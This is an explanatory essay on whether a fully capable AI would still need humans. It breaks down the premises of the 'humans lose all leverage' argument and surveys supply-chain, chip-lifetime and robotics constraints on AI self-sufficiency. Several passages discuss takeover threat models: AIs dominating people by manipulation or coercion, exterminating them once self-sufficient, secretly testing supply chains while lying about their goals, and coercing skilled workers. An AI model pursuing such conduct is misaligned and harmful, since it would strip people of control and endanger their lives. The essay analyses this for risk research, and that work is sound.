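# Would a Fully Capable AI Still Need People? The Argument That Humans Lose All Leverage, and What It Assumes

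## What the claim says and which premises it needs

Some people in AI safety argue that humans will lose all leverage over AI once it can run the physical world without them. Today AI depends on people for nearly everything, including mining quartz, staffing chip factories and repairing power lines. They expect this dependence to end as machines take over such work. Human work and cooperation would then be worth nothing to the AI, and people would have no means left of influencing how it treats them.

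The opposite view dates back to at least 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler argued that machines would need people to help them reproduce. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later told an interviewer that it is very hard to rid a complex system of all its dependencies, and that humanity would serve machines as a kind of backup, since people would build such machines again if the existing ones were lost. Both arguments appear in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Wanted: the "AIs will need humans" arguments*, which a writer started to collect such arguments for a survey of AI risk. The writer distinguished an AI that *needs* people, and would lose something irreplaceable without them, from one that merely gains by trading with people and would end up somewhat poorer without them.

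### The argument in numbered form

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the starkest version of the claim on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*. They argue that human involvement would help with almost none of the problems faced by a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at every mental task. If it is building a power plant, they write, people "will just slow you down". They cite chess, where a team of human and computer beats a human but plays worse than the computer alone, and medical diagnosis, where doctors working with an AI often do worse than the AI by itself. They also argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need people for a diversity of perspectives, because it could design AI minds far more varied than human ones and run them on less energy.

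All of that is about usefulness, and usefulness isn't the only hold one party can have over another. (A neighbour who contributes nothing to a household can still take it to court.) The full argument has to close off the other routes too:

1. Machines can do every task in the AI's own upkeep and reproduction.
2. Enough of those machines are in place to form a closed supply chain, one that makes all its own parts, materials and energy.
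3. Human work is then worth less than the resources people use.
4. The AI does not rely on people's compliance with law, property or money.
5. People cannot impose costs that matter to the AI.

So people have no leverage over it. A further conclusion, that people come to harm, needs one more premise:

6. The AI wants what people hold and does not care about them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) states most of these premises as one, that humans cease to have enough leverage over AI as it grows more capable. Mohseni calls this an assumption and defends it but does not derive it. Splitting it up makes it easier to see which part a critic is denying.

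### Self-sufficient AI

The premises about machine ability and closed supply chains together describe what Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined the term in January 2026 in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*. She applies it to a set of AI systems together with their chips, the industries that make and power the chips, and the robots that build and maintain those industries. The set is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

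The word "indefinitely" makes this a hard test. A data centre that ran for another month on stored fuel would fail it. To avoid powering down, the machines would have to repair and eventually replace every power plant, building and chip as it wore out. To multiply, they might first make their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but at some point they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. Cotra adds that over longer periods they would also need substitutes for materials that run short, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

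Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as capability, so it matters whether anyone has built the robots and handed over the work. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had earlier proposed a similar test for artificial general intelligence that covers only capability, according to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher: if all humans disappeared and the AI were loaded into a robot body, could it carry on civilisation by itself? Suppose an AI could run every power plant on Earth, but people still built and maintained them all. If those people died, the AI would have the ability that the argument requires, but without a supply chain it might struggle to produce enough robots before the grid failed.

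Cotra counts this as a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate as soon as they can, and thinks that anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about the future in an important way. Opinions on timing differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra gives better than even odds within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives less than 10% within twenty.

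Self-sufficiency is also a late milestone. AIs would need it before killing everyone, because otherwise they would destroy the support they depend on. But Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. They might get that work by manipulation or coercion. So if AIs cannot run the whole supply chain without people, they have a strong reason not to exterminate people, but a much weaker reason not to dominate them.

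### Three senses of "useless"

An AI that can manage without people might still profit from employing them, depending on prices.

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by using a resource. If a woman lends her spare room to a cousin for free when a lodger would have paid $600 a month, her opportunity cost is $600 a month. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies the idea to work, noting that people have limited time, AI has limited compute (computing capacity), and compute used on an easy task is not available for a hard one. That gives an AI a reason to leave some tasks to people. But the land and energy that people use also have an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever the AI could have made with them.

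*Marginal product* is the extra output from one more unit of an input, such as one more worker. Say a café sells 300 cups a day with two baristas and 340 with three. The third barista's marginal product is 40 cups a day. If the owner makes $2 a cup before wages, the third barista adds $80 a day, and the owner has no commercial reason to pay that barista more than that.

The same café can show three different things that people mean by "useless":

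- A fourth barista finds every machine occupied, and sales stay at 340. This person contributes nothing.
- The third barista brings in $80 a day, but food, rent and the bus cost $100. This person contributes something, though less than their own upkeep.
- A fifth barista crowds the counter, and sales drop to 330. This person is in the way, and the owner would do better to pay them a little to stay at home.

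Writers on the subject mix these together. In a later issue of *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra describes a team of a human and a chess computer that can draw against another computer only if the human defers to the machine on every move. She calls the human "pure deadweight", meaning that the human contributes nothing. She then defines *supremacy* as the point at which removing people from a sector would raise its output, which means that people are in the way, but she also explains it as the point where people are no longer worth the overhead of dealing with them or the cost of their food. The cost of food is a matter of upkeep, since a farmhand can add to the harvest and still eat more than they add.

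The argument needs only the upkeep sense. Yudkowsky illustrates it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) with horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived, but whose work did not always pay for their hay. Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. *On comparative advantage and AGI* objects that the principle shows who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone gets paid. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* adds that dealing with people has transaction costs and that people would probably use valuable inputs less efficiently. If those losses are large enough, dealing with people would be a net loss even before counting their upkeep.

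A person's upkeep matters to the AI only if the AI pays for it or could otherwise get the resources that person uses. If people own their farms securely and feed themselves, the AI loses nothing when they eat, and it could still buy even a small amount of work from them. Yudkowsky makes the related point that the textbook arithmetic only works if everyone's labour continues to exist. So the premise about the value of human work depends on the premise about law and property, because low pay threatens people's survival much more when nothing protects what they already own.

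### Leverage, and the further step to harm

*Leverage* is the ability to change what another party does by withholding something it needs or imposing a cost on it. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the blogger Fernando Borretti distinguishes having leverage from having a job. Truck drivers can halt an economy by striking and podcasters can't, though podcasting may well be the nicer job. He imagines a future of full employment in care work, live performance and craft brewing in which nobody could force a concession from whoever controls the machines. Leverage also takes coordination. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were too poor, illiterate and dispersed to act together and use that as leverage.

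People could withhold more than their work. An AI whose machines did all the labour might still want people to honour its contracts, recognise its property and accept its money. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would, and argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could coordinate with each other without including people. They add that a single AI might dominate and have no equals to coordinate with.

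People's remaining leverage is the power to do damage through sabotage, shutdown or war. Mohseni measures this damage against the AI's total productive capacity, so wrecking one data centre is a serious threat to an AI that has ten but a small one to an AI that has ten thousand.

If all five premises hold, people have no leverage, but that doesn't settle how they will live. Nurses look after a patient in a coma, for example, even though the patient can neither withhold anything from them nor threaten them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. Many people would consider that a grave loss, though a different one from poverty or death.

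This is why the sixth premise has two halves. An AI that cared about people might protect them without getting anything in return, and an AI that had no use for their land, energy or materials would have little reason to disturb them. Mohseni uses an AI's preferences to summarize what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states, so "wants" and "cares" need not imply feelings here.

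Being useful also doesn't guarantee good treatment. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to hens, which are still the most efficient source of eggs. Factory farms keep them in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. In the terms used here, farmers depend on hens, but hens have no leverage because they cannot decide to withhold their eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would have to care about people "at least a little" to keep them alive and well.

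### Who "the AI" is

So far "the AI" has meant systems that pursue their own goals, which may differ from what their developers intended. Many people who worry about lost leverage are thinking instead of obedient machines controlled by a few owners. Borretti's essay is mostly about this second case. He expects power to go to the few humans who give orders to the AIs that control the weapons, though he thinks those humans would probably lose it to their AIs eventually.

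Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the case about owners in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that powerful actors such as states and corporations care about ordinary people for two reasons. People offer a return on investment, through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or by credible threats. AI that replaces labour removes the return. Drago and Laine compare the result to oil-dependent states, which can collect revenue without educating or employing most of their citizens.

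The premises change when the other party is a group of owners rather than the AI itself. The supply chain can still depend on the owners and a small staff, but it has to run without almost everyone else. The owners may also still want property law, if only to settle who owns what among themselves. The argument now depends on whether the owners, rather than the AI, care about everyone else. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the alignment problem (getting an AI's goals to match people's interests) moves from the machines to the people who control them.

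Oil states also show that a ruler's financial independence does not determine how the population fares. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 from 1995 to 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain welfare spending in states like Oman by credible threats of revolt. If they are right, Omanis had leverage because they could threaten the ruler, even though the state did not depend on their work for its income. Drago and Laine doubt that people would keep this leverage, because they expect AI to let rulers spot nearly every major threat early and cheap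 drones to defeat armed uprisings.

### Who presses the claim and who resists it

Yudkowsky and Soares make the claim about AIs with their own goals, and Mohseni states it mathematically. Borretti, Drago and Laine make it mainly about owners. Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue for a slower version, in which states and economies stop serving people as they stop relying on them. This worry, known as "gradual disempowerment", had reached mainstream news by October 2026, when the CBS News article *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reported researchers' calls to prepare for it.

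Critics deny different premises. Lee doubts that robots will match the dexterity, durability and low cost of human bodies any time soon. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The economics writer Noah Smith accepts for the sake of argument that AI could be better at everything, but argues that people could still have well-paid jobs because the amount of AI is limited. He allows an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, because it could then be profitable to starve people and build more AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counts on people remaining interested in other people.

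Another group of writers defends human institutions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes giving AIs property rights so that they come to rely on the property system. Killing or robbing people would then undermine a system the AIs value greatly. Matthew Barnett, in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), also wants a legal framework that gives AIs reasons to avoid theft and violent rebellion. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that rights to make contracts and hold property would let humans and AIs trade repeatedly, and that in the long run trade creates immense value while violence destroys it. They exclude the most capable AIs from this argument, conceding that such AIs might need nothing from people.

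The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the idea that AI will be a rival to humans. He argues that AI systems will be subservient to humans however intelligent they become, because humans set their goals.

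## The supply chain an AI would have to run by itself

The argument holds only if the supply chain that keeps AI running can work without people, and today people work at every stage of it. If everyone left, some stages could fail within days and others would last for years, but an AI on its own would eventually have to run them all.

### Electricity and cooling

A data centre stops running when it loses power. Grid operators balance supply and demand around the clock, while crews refuel power stations, repair storm damage and replace worn equipment.

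Burleigh (2026), in *Goldman Sachs says America’s energy sector will need 500,000 more workers*, puts the US energy workforce at roughly 8.5 million in 2024. That number overstates how many people keep the power on, because about 5 million of them worked in energy efficiency or made motor vehicles and parts, according to the Department of Energy's *2025 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2025). The other 3.5 million worked in fuels, power generation, and transmission, distribution and storage. The total fell to 8.4 million in 2025. For that year, MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew* lists 919,000 people in generation and 1.5 million in transmission, distribution and storage. Many of them serve homes and ordinary businesses, which an AI could stop supplying with power.

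Fortune (2026) reported a widely quoted Goldman Sachs estimate that the United States needs 500,000 new workers to build and power data centres. But the bank's own analysis expects about 510,000 new jobs by 2030 to meet all growth in electricity demand, and data centres account for only 1 percentage point of the 2.5% annual growth. About 300,000 of the jobs are in making, building and operating power technologies, and 207,000 are in transmission and grid connections. *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a different part of the bank puts the need at 760,000. Most of the estimated work is for expansion, so an AI that stopped growing could do without much of it until its plants wore out.

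The AI would then have to do all the work of building new data centres. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the labour at about five person-years for each megawatt of new data centre and six for each megawatt of new generation. A one-gigawatt site with its own power supply would therefore take about 11,000 person-years, or 5,500 people working for two years. Electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians do most of this work.

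Machines have begun to do a little of the upkeep. Burleigh reports that in 2026 China's State Grid announced a $1 billion plan to use about 8,500 robots to inspect and maintain the country's power network.

### Repairs inside the data centre

Large AI clusters break down often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. With eight GPUs to a server, a common arrangement, that is about nine interruptions a day for the whole job. Hardware caused 78% of them. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure roughly every 30 minutes.

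Software can handle many of these failures alone. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, in which it resolved 73%. Other faults need someone to reset, repair or replace a part. On the cluster that *SIGMA* (2025) describes, software recovered most jobs automatically, but repairs to the machines had to wait for outside companies to service the processors. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month and that many of those faults needed the vendor's help.

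If 2% of the remaining servers failed each month and nobody fixed them, half would be dead after 34 months. At 5% a month, it would take 14 months. An AI could slow the loss by moving working parts from one dead server to another, if it had dexterous enough robots.

### Chip factories, mines and machine makers

The AI could use salvaged chips for a while, but it would eventually need new ones. A chip factory, or *fab*, builds circuits in layers on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Lithography machines print the pattern for each layer with light, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

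ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers, more than 44,000 employees and sales of 535 lithography and other systems that year. The supplier count probably includes firms that provide no machine parts, and leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers. In ASML's *Strategic report*, chief executive Christophe Fouquet writes that the company's newest EUV machine took almost ten years of work. An AI that inherited working machines could put off building new ones, but would still need spare parts for the old ones.

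Lee expects that machines already handle most routine tasks in chip factories, and that people are there largely because equipment breaks down and somebody has to work the night shift. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, including how much of the physical work is automated at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips.

Fabs also need silicon, gases and chemicals of extreme purity, because traces of the wrong element can ruin a chip. The raw materials come from mines, and although companies such as Caterpillar sell self-driving mining equipment, Lee points out that if a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do whatever the machines can't. Someone also has to be on site to work on telephone poles, get into crawl spaces and unload self-driving trucks. These jobs are scattered across the world, so robots in a single city couldn't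 do them all.

Every stage depends on other factories for its pumps, motors, bearings and robots. People have long wanted to automate those factories. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese plant, due to open in late 1980, in which robots would make other robots. They call it the first "unmanned" factory in the machinery industry. It was to have 100 supervisory staff, growing to 200 as the plant expanded, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary factory with the same output. Cutting that many jobs saves a lot of money, but the plant would still depend on the people who remained.

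### Closure and the last few per cent

*Closure* is the share of its inputs that an industrial system can make itself. The idea grew out of work by the mathematician John von Neumann, who imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine would pick out the parts it needed, assemble a copy of itself and then copy its instructions onto the new machine's memory tape. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a 1980 summer study, points out that this machine is supplied with finished parts rather than having to make them.

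The NASA team wanted to land a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that could grow and copy itself using lunar soil. The chapter's *Feasibility* section lists three requirements for full closure. The factory must be able to shape matter in every way needed to build itself, supply enough energy in the right form, and control the whole process. It must also make enough of every kind of part, quickly enough.

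Listing the parts is hard because the machine that makes a part has parts of its own. Let *r* be the average number of new kinds of part that each part adds to the list. If *r* is greater than 1, the list grows for ever and the system can never close, meaning it can never make all its own parts. If *r* is less than 1, a list that starts with *N* parts grows to *N*/(1 − *r*). Starting from 1,000 parts, the total is 2,000 when *r* is 0.5, 10,000 when *r* is 0.9, and 100,000 when *r* is 0.99. So a closed system might be possible but enormous. The team noted that the world economy, with people running it, already makes all the machines it uses, but they didn't know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

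Preliminary studies of space manufacturing suggested that 90–96% closure was attainable. Engineers called the remaining 4–10% "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that a body needs in small amounts but can't make. They included ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics, which are hard to make on the Moon but light enough to ship from Earth.

Counting by weight suits a lunar factory better than an AI. A factory could produce 96% of its own weight in girders, motors and casings without making any of the chips an AI needs to run.

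The NASA team also calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every element it needed. A simple design using 18 elements would need 45 kg of soil for each kilogram of factory. A factory using the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would need 2,984 kg. Either factory could get more than 90% of its materials from 14 kg or less. The rest requires much more soil because the factory has to keep digging until it has enough of the scarcest element. Mines on Earth have richer ores, so the exact figures would differ, but a factory on Earth that needs many rare elements has a similar problem.

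Filling a gap can also create new ones, because a factory that adds a machine to make ball bearings then has to make that machine's parts and tools too. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, suggest starting with a system that can't fully copy itself and closing the gaps over time. Their modelling suggests that landing 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years could be enough. Until the last gap closed, the lunar industry would still need deliveries from Earth.

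### Two hundred inputs at 99%

Suppose an AI needs 200 essential inputs and has a 99% chance of being able to supply each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that it can supply all of them is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or about 13%.

Raising the chance for each input to 99.9% raises the overall probability to 82%. With many required inputs, small differences in the reliability of each one greatly change the overall probability.

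But the inputs probably aren't independent. An AI that can work out how to repair a pump can probably do the same for a compressor, and a robot that can repair one may be able to repair the other. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI is broadly competent. If it is, it has a 99.9% chance of covering each input, and if it isn't, it has a 90.9% chance. The average for any single input is still 99%, but the chance of covering all 200 is now about 74%.

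Other connections between inputs lower the chance of covering all 200. If the inputs compete for the same few robots, supplying one makes it harder to supply the next. Even if each input has a 99% chance of being supplied, the chance of covering all of them could be anything from zero to 99%, depending on how much the failures overlap. A missing input also needn't be fatal right away, since the AI might have a stockpile or find a substitute.

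### Wear against rebuilding

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because its GPUs would last about five to seven years and it would have killed the people who know how to make more.

Estimates of chip lifetimes vary partly because people define "lifetime" differently. Critics of the AI boom say two or three years, while the chipmaker Nvidia defends four to six, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Much of that dispute is about money. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more work per watt, so an owner with limited electricity may be better off replacing an old chip that still works. An AI that couldn't buy new chips would keep using the old ones.

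GPUs often physically last longer than the critics suggest. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the claim of "three years at most" to an anonymous source quoted by an anonymous investor. He points to Titan, a supercomputer in Tennessee. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years, and between 60% and more than 90% survived six, depending on their position. Google has reported processors still in heavy use after eight years. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

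However, people maintained Titan. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the machine's 18,688 GPUs went through three rounds of rework in nearly seven years. Newer chips may also be less reliable. *Leto* cites a study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on the H100 as on the older A100. Six years is a reasonable round number for planning, though many chips would fail sooner or last longer.

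A stranded AI's prospects depend on how many of its chips still work by the time it can make new ones. The AFP report gives a 9% annual failure rate from a study by Meta. If that rate stayed constant and nobody repaired anything, the share of chips still working after *t* years would be 0.91 to the power *t*. The last column of the table doubles the rate to allow for worse cooling and maintenance.

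| Years to restart chip production | Chips left at 9% a year | Chips left at 18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 55% |
| 6 | 57% | 30% |
| 10 | 39% | 14% |
| 20 | 15% | 2% |

An AI that could restart a chip fab within six years might well survive, because with no customers left to serve, it could switch off most of its chips and keep them as spares. After 20 years it would have little working hardware left, and probably less than the table shows, because hardware tends to fail faster as it ages.

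The chips' lifespan sets the deadline only if everything else lasts at least as long. If the grid failed in the first month, the AI would need another source of power, such as solar panels, which can last 25 years or more. One commenter on the AI Impacts post complains that it overstates the AI's difficulties by missing partial solutions like these.

AI Impacts adds that a cautious AI would have to test its whole supply chain before getting rid of people, and that people would spot this more easily than an AI lying about its goals. This is a good point if the AI has to work in secret, but if chipmakers automate their own fabs to save money, as Cotra expects, much of the testing would happen openly as ordinary business, and people would pay for it. The AI could instead coerce or persuade skilled workers to help until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the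 AI would need the cooperation of particular people all over the world.

The suicide argument also assumes that the AI wants to survive. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not care about survival, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

### What experienced workers know

Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing, with the machines and textbooks left behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the chip factories running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that experienced workers have never written down.

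According to CSIS, apprenticeships in the skilled trades that build data centres take four to five years, and new workers often learn to recognise hazards by watching older colleagues.

Cotra's first reply is that companies will already have trained AI systems on these tasks, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. Lee questions whether it is, since replacing people saves only their wages if they aren't what limits a fab's output. Cotra answers that TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet demand for AI chips, so automation would be profitable because it would make building more fabs easier. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspects that the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge may be what keeps TSMC from building them faster.

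ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral in 2025, partly to explore using AI in its products, research and operations. This is some sign of the commercial interest that Cotra expects, but it's still a long way from a robot that can do a fab technician's job. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, points out that companies have less incentive to automate obscure suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps.

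Her second reply is that AIs may become such good learners that they can manage without the missing workers. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This would cut the restart time, but faster thinking doesn't speed up every experiment. A wafer can spend months in an advanced fab, so the AIs might wait weeks to find out whether a change had worked. Each failed attempt also uses up materials and wears out equipment. Running many experiments at once and having old machine logs would help.

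The two replies apply to different situations. Training on the job has to happen while the workers are still there, and an AI trained that way would never face Lee's scenario. Learning by trial matters most if people vanish early, when the AI has the least time and the fewest machines. In the table's first case, cutting the restart from 20 years to three would leave the AI with 75% of its chips instead of 15%.

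An AI would need manual skills as well as hands. AI Impacts notes that most people have hands capable of any manual job, yet still find particular skills hard to learn.

### A simpler chain, or a different technology

An AI wouldn't have to copy the present supply chain. Companies organise production to make chips cheaply in huge volumes, and will depend on thousands of suppliers if that lowers the cost of each chip. An AI that valued independence more than cost might choose slower methods with fewer suppliers.

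The AI could, for example, draw circuits with a beam of electrons instead of printing whole patterns with EUV light. Electron-beam machines are far slower than EUV machines, one of which, a current ASML model, can process 230 wafers an hour, but the technology behind them is probably simpler. The AI could also use older, less efficient chip designs. According to figures Goedecke cites, Nvidia's B100 uses twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work, so the A100 needs two and a half times as much electricity for the same job.

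By NASA's figures, the simpler design, with 18 elements, also needed about one sixty-sixth as much lunar soil as the one with 84. Nobody has yet built a small closed system that makes modern computers, but people have had little reason to try because they can order parts from anywhere in the world.

The AI might also stop using silicon chips. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra speculates that AI could eventually run on microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which would copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Bacteria already build complete copies of themselves from simple ingredients, which no factory can do, but someone would still have to invent a version that runs AI models.

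Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop such machines, possibly before ordinary robots take over the existing supply chain. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find a way to develop them, but he thinks it might take decades. During the research, the AI would still need its old chips and power stations, and someone to do the lab work.

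## Whether robots can do the manual work

Whichever supply chain an AI chose, its machines would have to take over the manual work that people do today. Factories have used robot arms for about sixty years, but a typical arm stays in one spot and repeats one movement on parts that always arrive in the same position. Repairing a pump in a power station is harder because the bolts may have rusted, the pump may be hidden behind a pipe, and the worker has to feel whether the spanner is slipping. The same worker may also have to do quite different jobs, such as clearing a blocked drain.

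To replace this worker, a robot would have to handle unfamiliar objects, sense how hard it was pressing and whether its grip was slipping, and fit into cramped spaces. It would also have to work long hours and be cheap to repair. Several companies hope to achieve this with *humanoids*, roughly human-shaped robots that could use tools and buildings designed for people.

### Brain or body

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet, but they disagree about why. Cotra leans towards blaming the software that controls them. She thinks software was also the main obstacle for driverless cars. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful quickly, because a company can copy a program onto robots it has already sold.

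Lee thinks robot bodies are also far behind. Picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, and the human hand has many touch sensors that help with this. He also compares the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee suspects that making robots that heal themselves, as a cut finger does, may take a radically different technology. Nobody knows how to build an aeroplane that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch, although aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects.

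Operating a robot by remote control partly tests whether its body or its software is limiting it. If the robot can't repair a pump on its own but can when a person controls it, its body is good enough and the problem is its software. If the person also fails, the problem may be the body or the controls, which usually give the operator little sense of touch.

### The missing touch data

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, thinks that the lack of touch is the central problem. In 2025 Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued that humanoid makers had drawn the wrong lesson from recent successes in AI. (He has a stake in the matter, since his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids.)

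Computers learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text by training on huge collections of examples. Companies such as Tesla and Figure, an American humanoid maker, planned to teach robots manual skills the same way, using videos of people at work. Brooks replies that the earlier successes relied on engineers who first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. Image systems drew on a long history of cameras, and language models on writing. But nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. A video of someone tightening a bolt shows how their fingers move without recording what they feel.

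Human hands feel a great deal. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He also describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

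But she does eventually light the match, even though she had spent her life relying on her fingertips. One reader of the essay objected that a machine could learn the same task from the start with different inputs, such as infrared, ultrasound or motion sensors. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Collier mentions a similar argument about driverless cars, which make up for the limits of their cameras with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Brooks replied that he was arguing only against the idea that ordinary colour cameras would be enough, not against such solutions. His argument therefore gives good reason to doubt one training method, but much less reason to doubt that robots will ever become dexterous.

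Another reader pointed out that sceptics had once expected language models to fail because the models had no experience of the things words refer to. Brooks accepts that the models' success surprised most researchers, including him. But language models could learn from the text of the internet, while robot makers have to collect much of their data themselves. Usually a person guides a robot through the same short task hundreds of times, and Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, on the limits of this method. The data don't include touch or the forces at the wrist, and Holson estimates the precision at one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels.

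Brooks also criticizes robots' hands. Most industrial robots still use suction cups or two parallel fingers, because nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. But he is arguing against the claim that humanoids can take over human jobs without any change to the workplace, and an AI could change the workplace. He notes that shippers have moved towards soft packages partly because suction cups grip them well. Lee likewise accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines, for example with bigger knobs. Existing mines and power stations would need a lot of rebuilding, and people would have to do much of it.

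Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking humanoid in case it falls, because a robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much and needs about eight times the energy to move in the same way. This would matter less to an AI operating without people, since a fall would damage only equipment. But while people are still around, the danger makes it harder for robots to work alongside those whose jobs they are supposed to learn.

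### How many robots there are and what they do

Companies now make humanoid robots in large numbers. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Other counts differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites another research firm's estimate of 19,100 and a Chinese industry group's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Yicai's *2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026). Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, reports an estimate of roughly 13,000 for all of 2025.

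Most of these robots don't do the kind of work an AI would need. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and another 19% greeted or served the public. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a very different split, with over 70% in industrial and commercial use, but "commercial" may well include robots in shops and reception areas. Yicai reports that robots serving people in parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

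If Cotra is right about software, some of the robots that now dance on stage could later do useful work. But Counterpoint notes strong demand for small models in entertainment and research, and better software wouldn't make a small robot strong enough to lift a pump. The word "humanoid" is also used more loosely now. Galbot, the third-largest maker in Counterpoint's ranking, sells a two-armed model on wheels for heavy loads. Brooks predicted that humanoids would get wheels and simple grippers but keep the name.

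### Trials in factories and shops

A robot in a warehouse crate does no work, and a robot that someone steers all day saves little labour. AGIBOT, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, has proposed a measure that accounts for both. As O’Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, explains, it multiplies three numbers:

robots in use × hours each works without help × output relative to a person.

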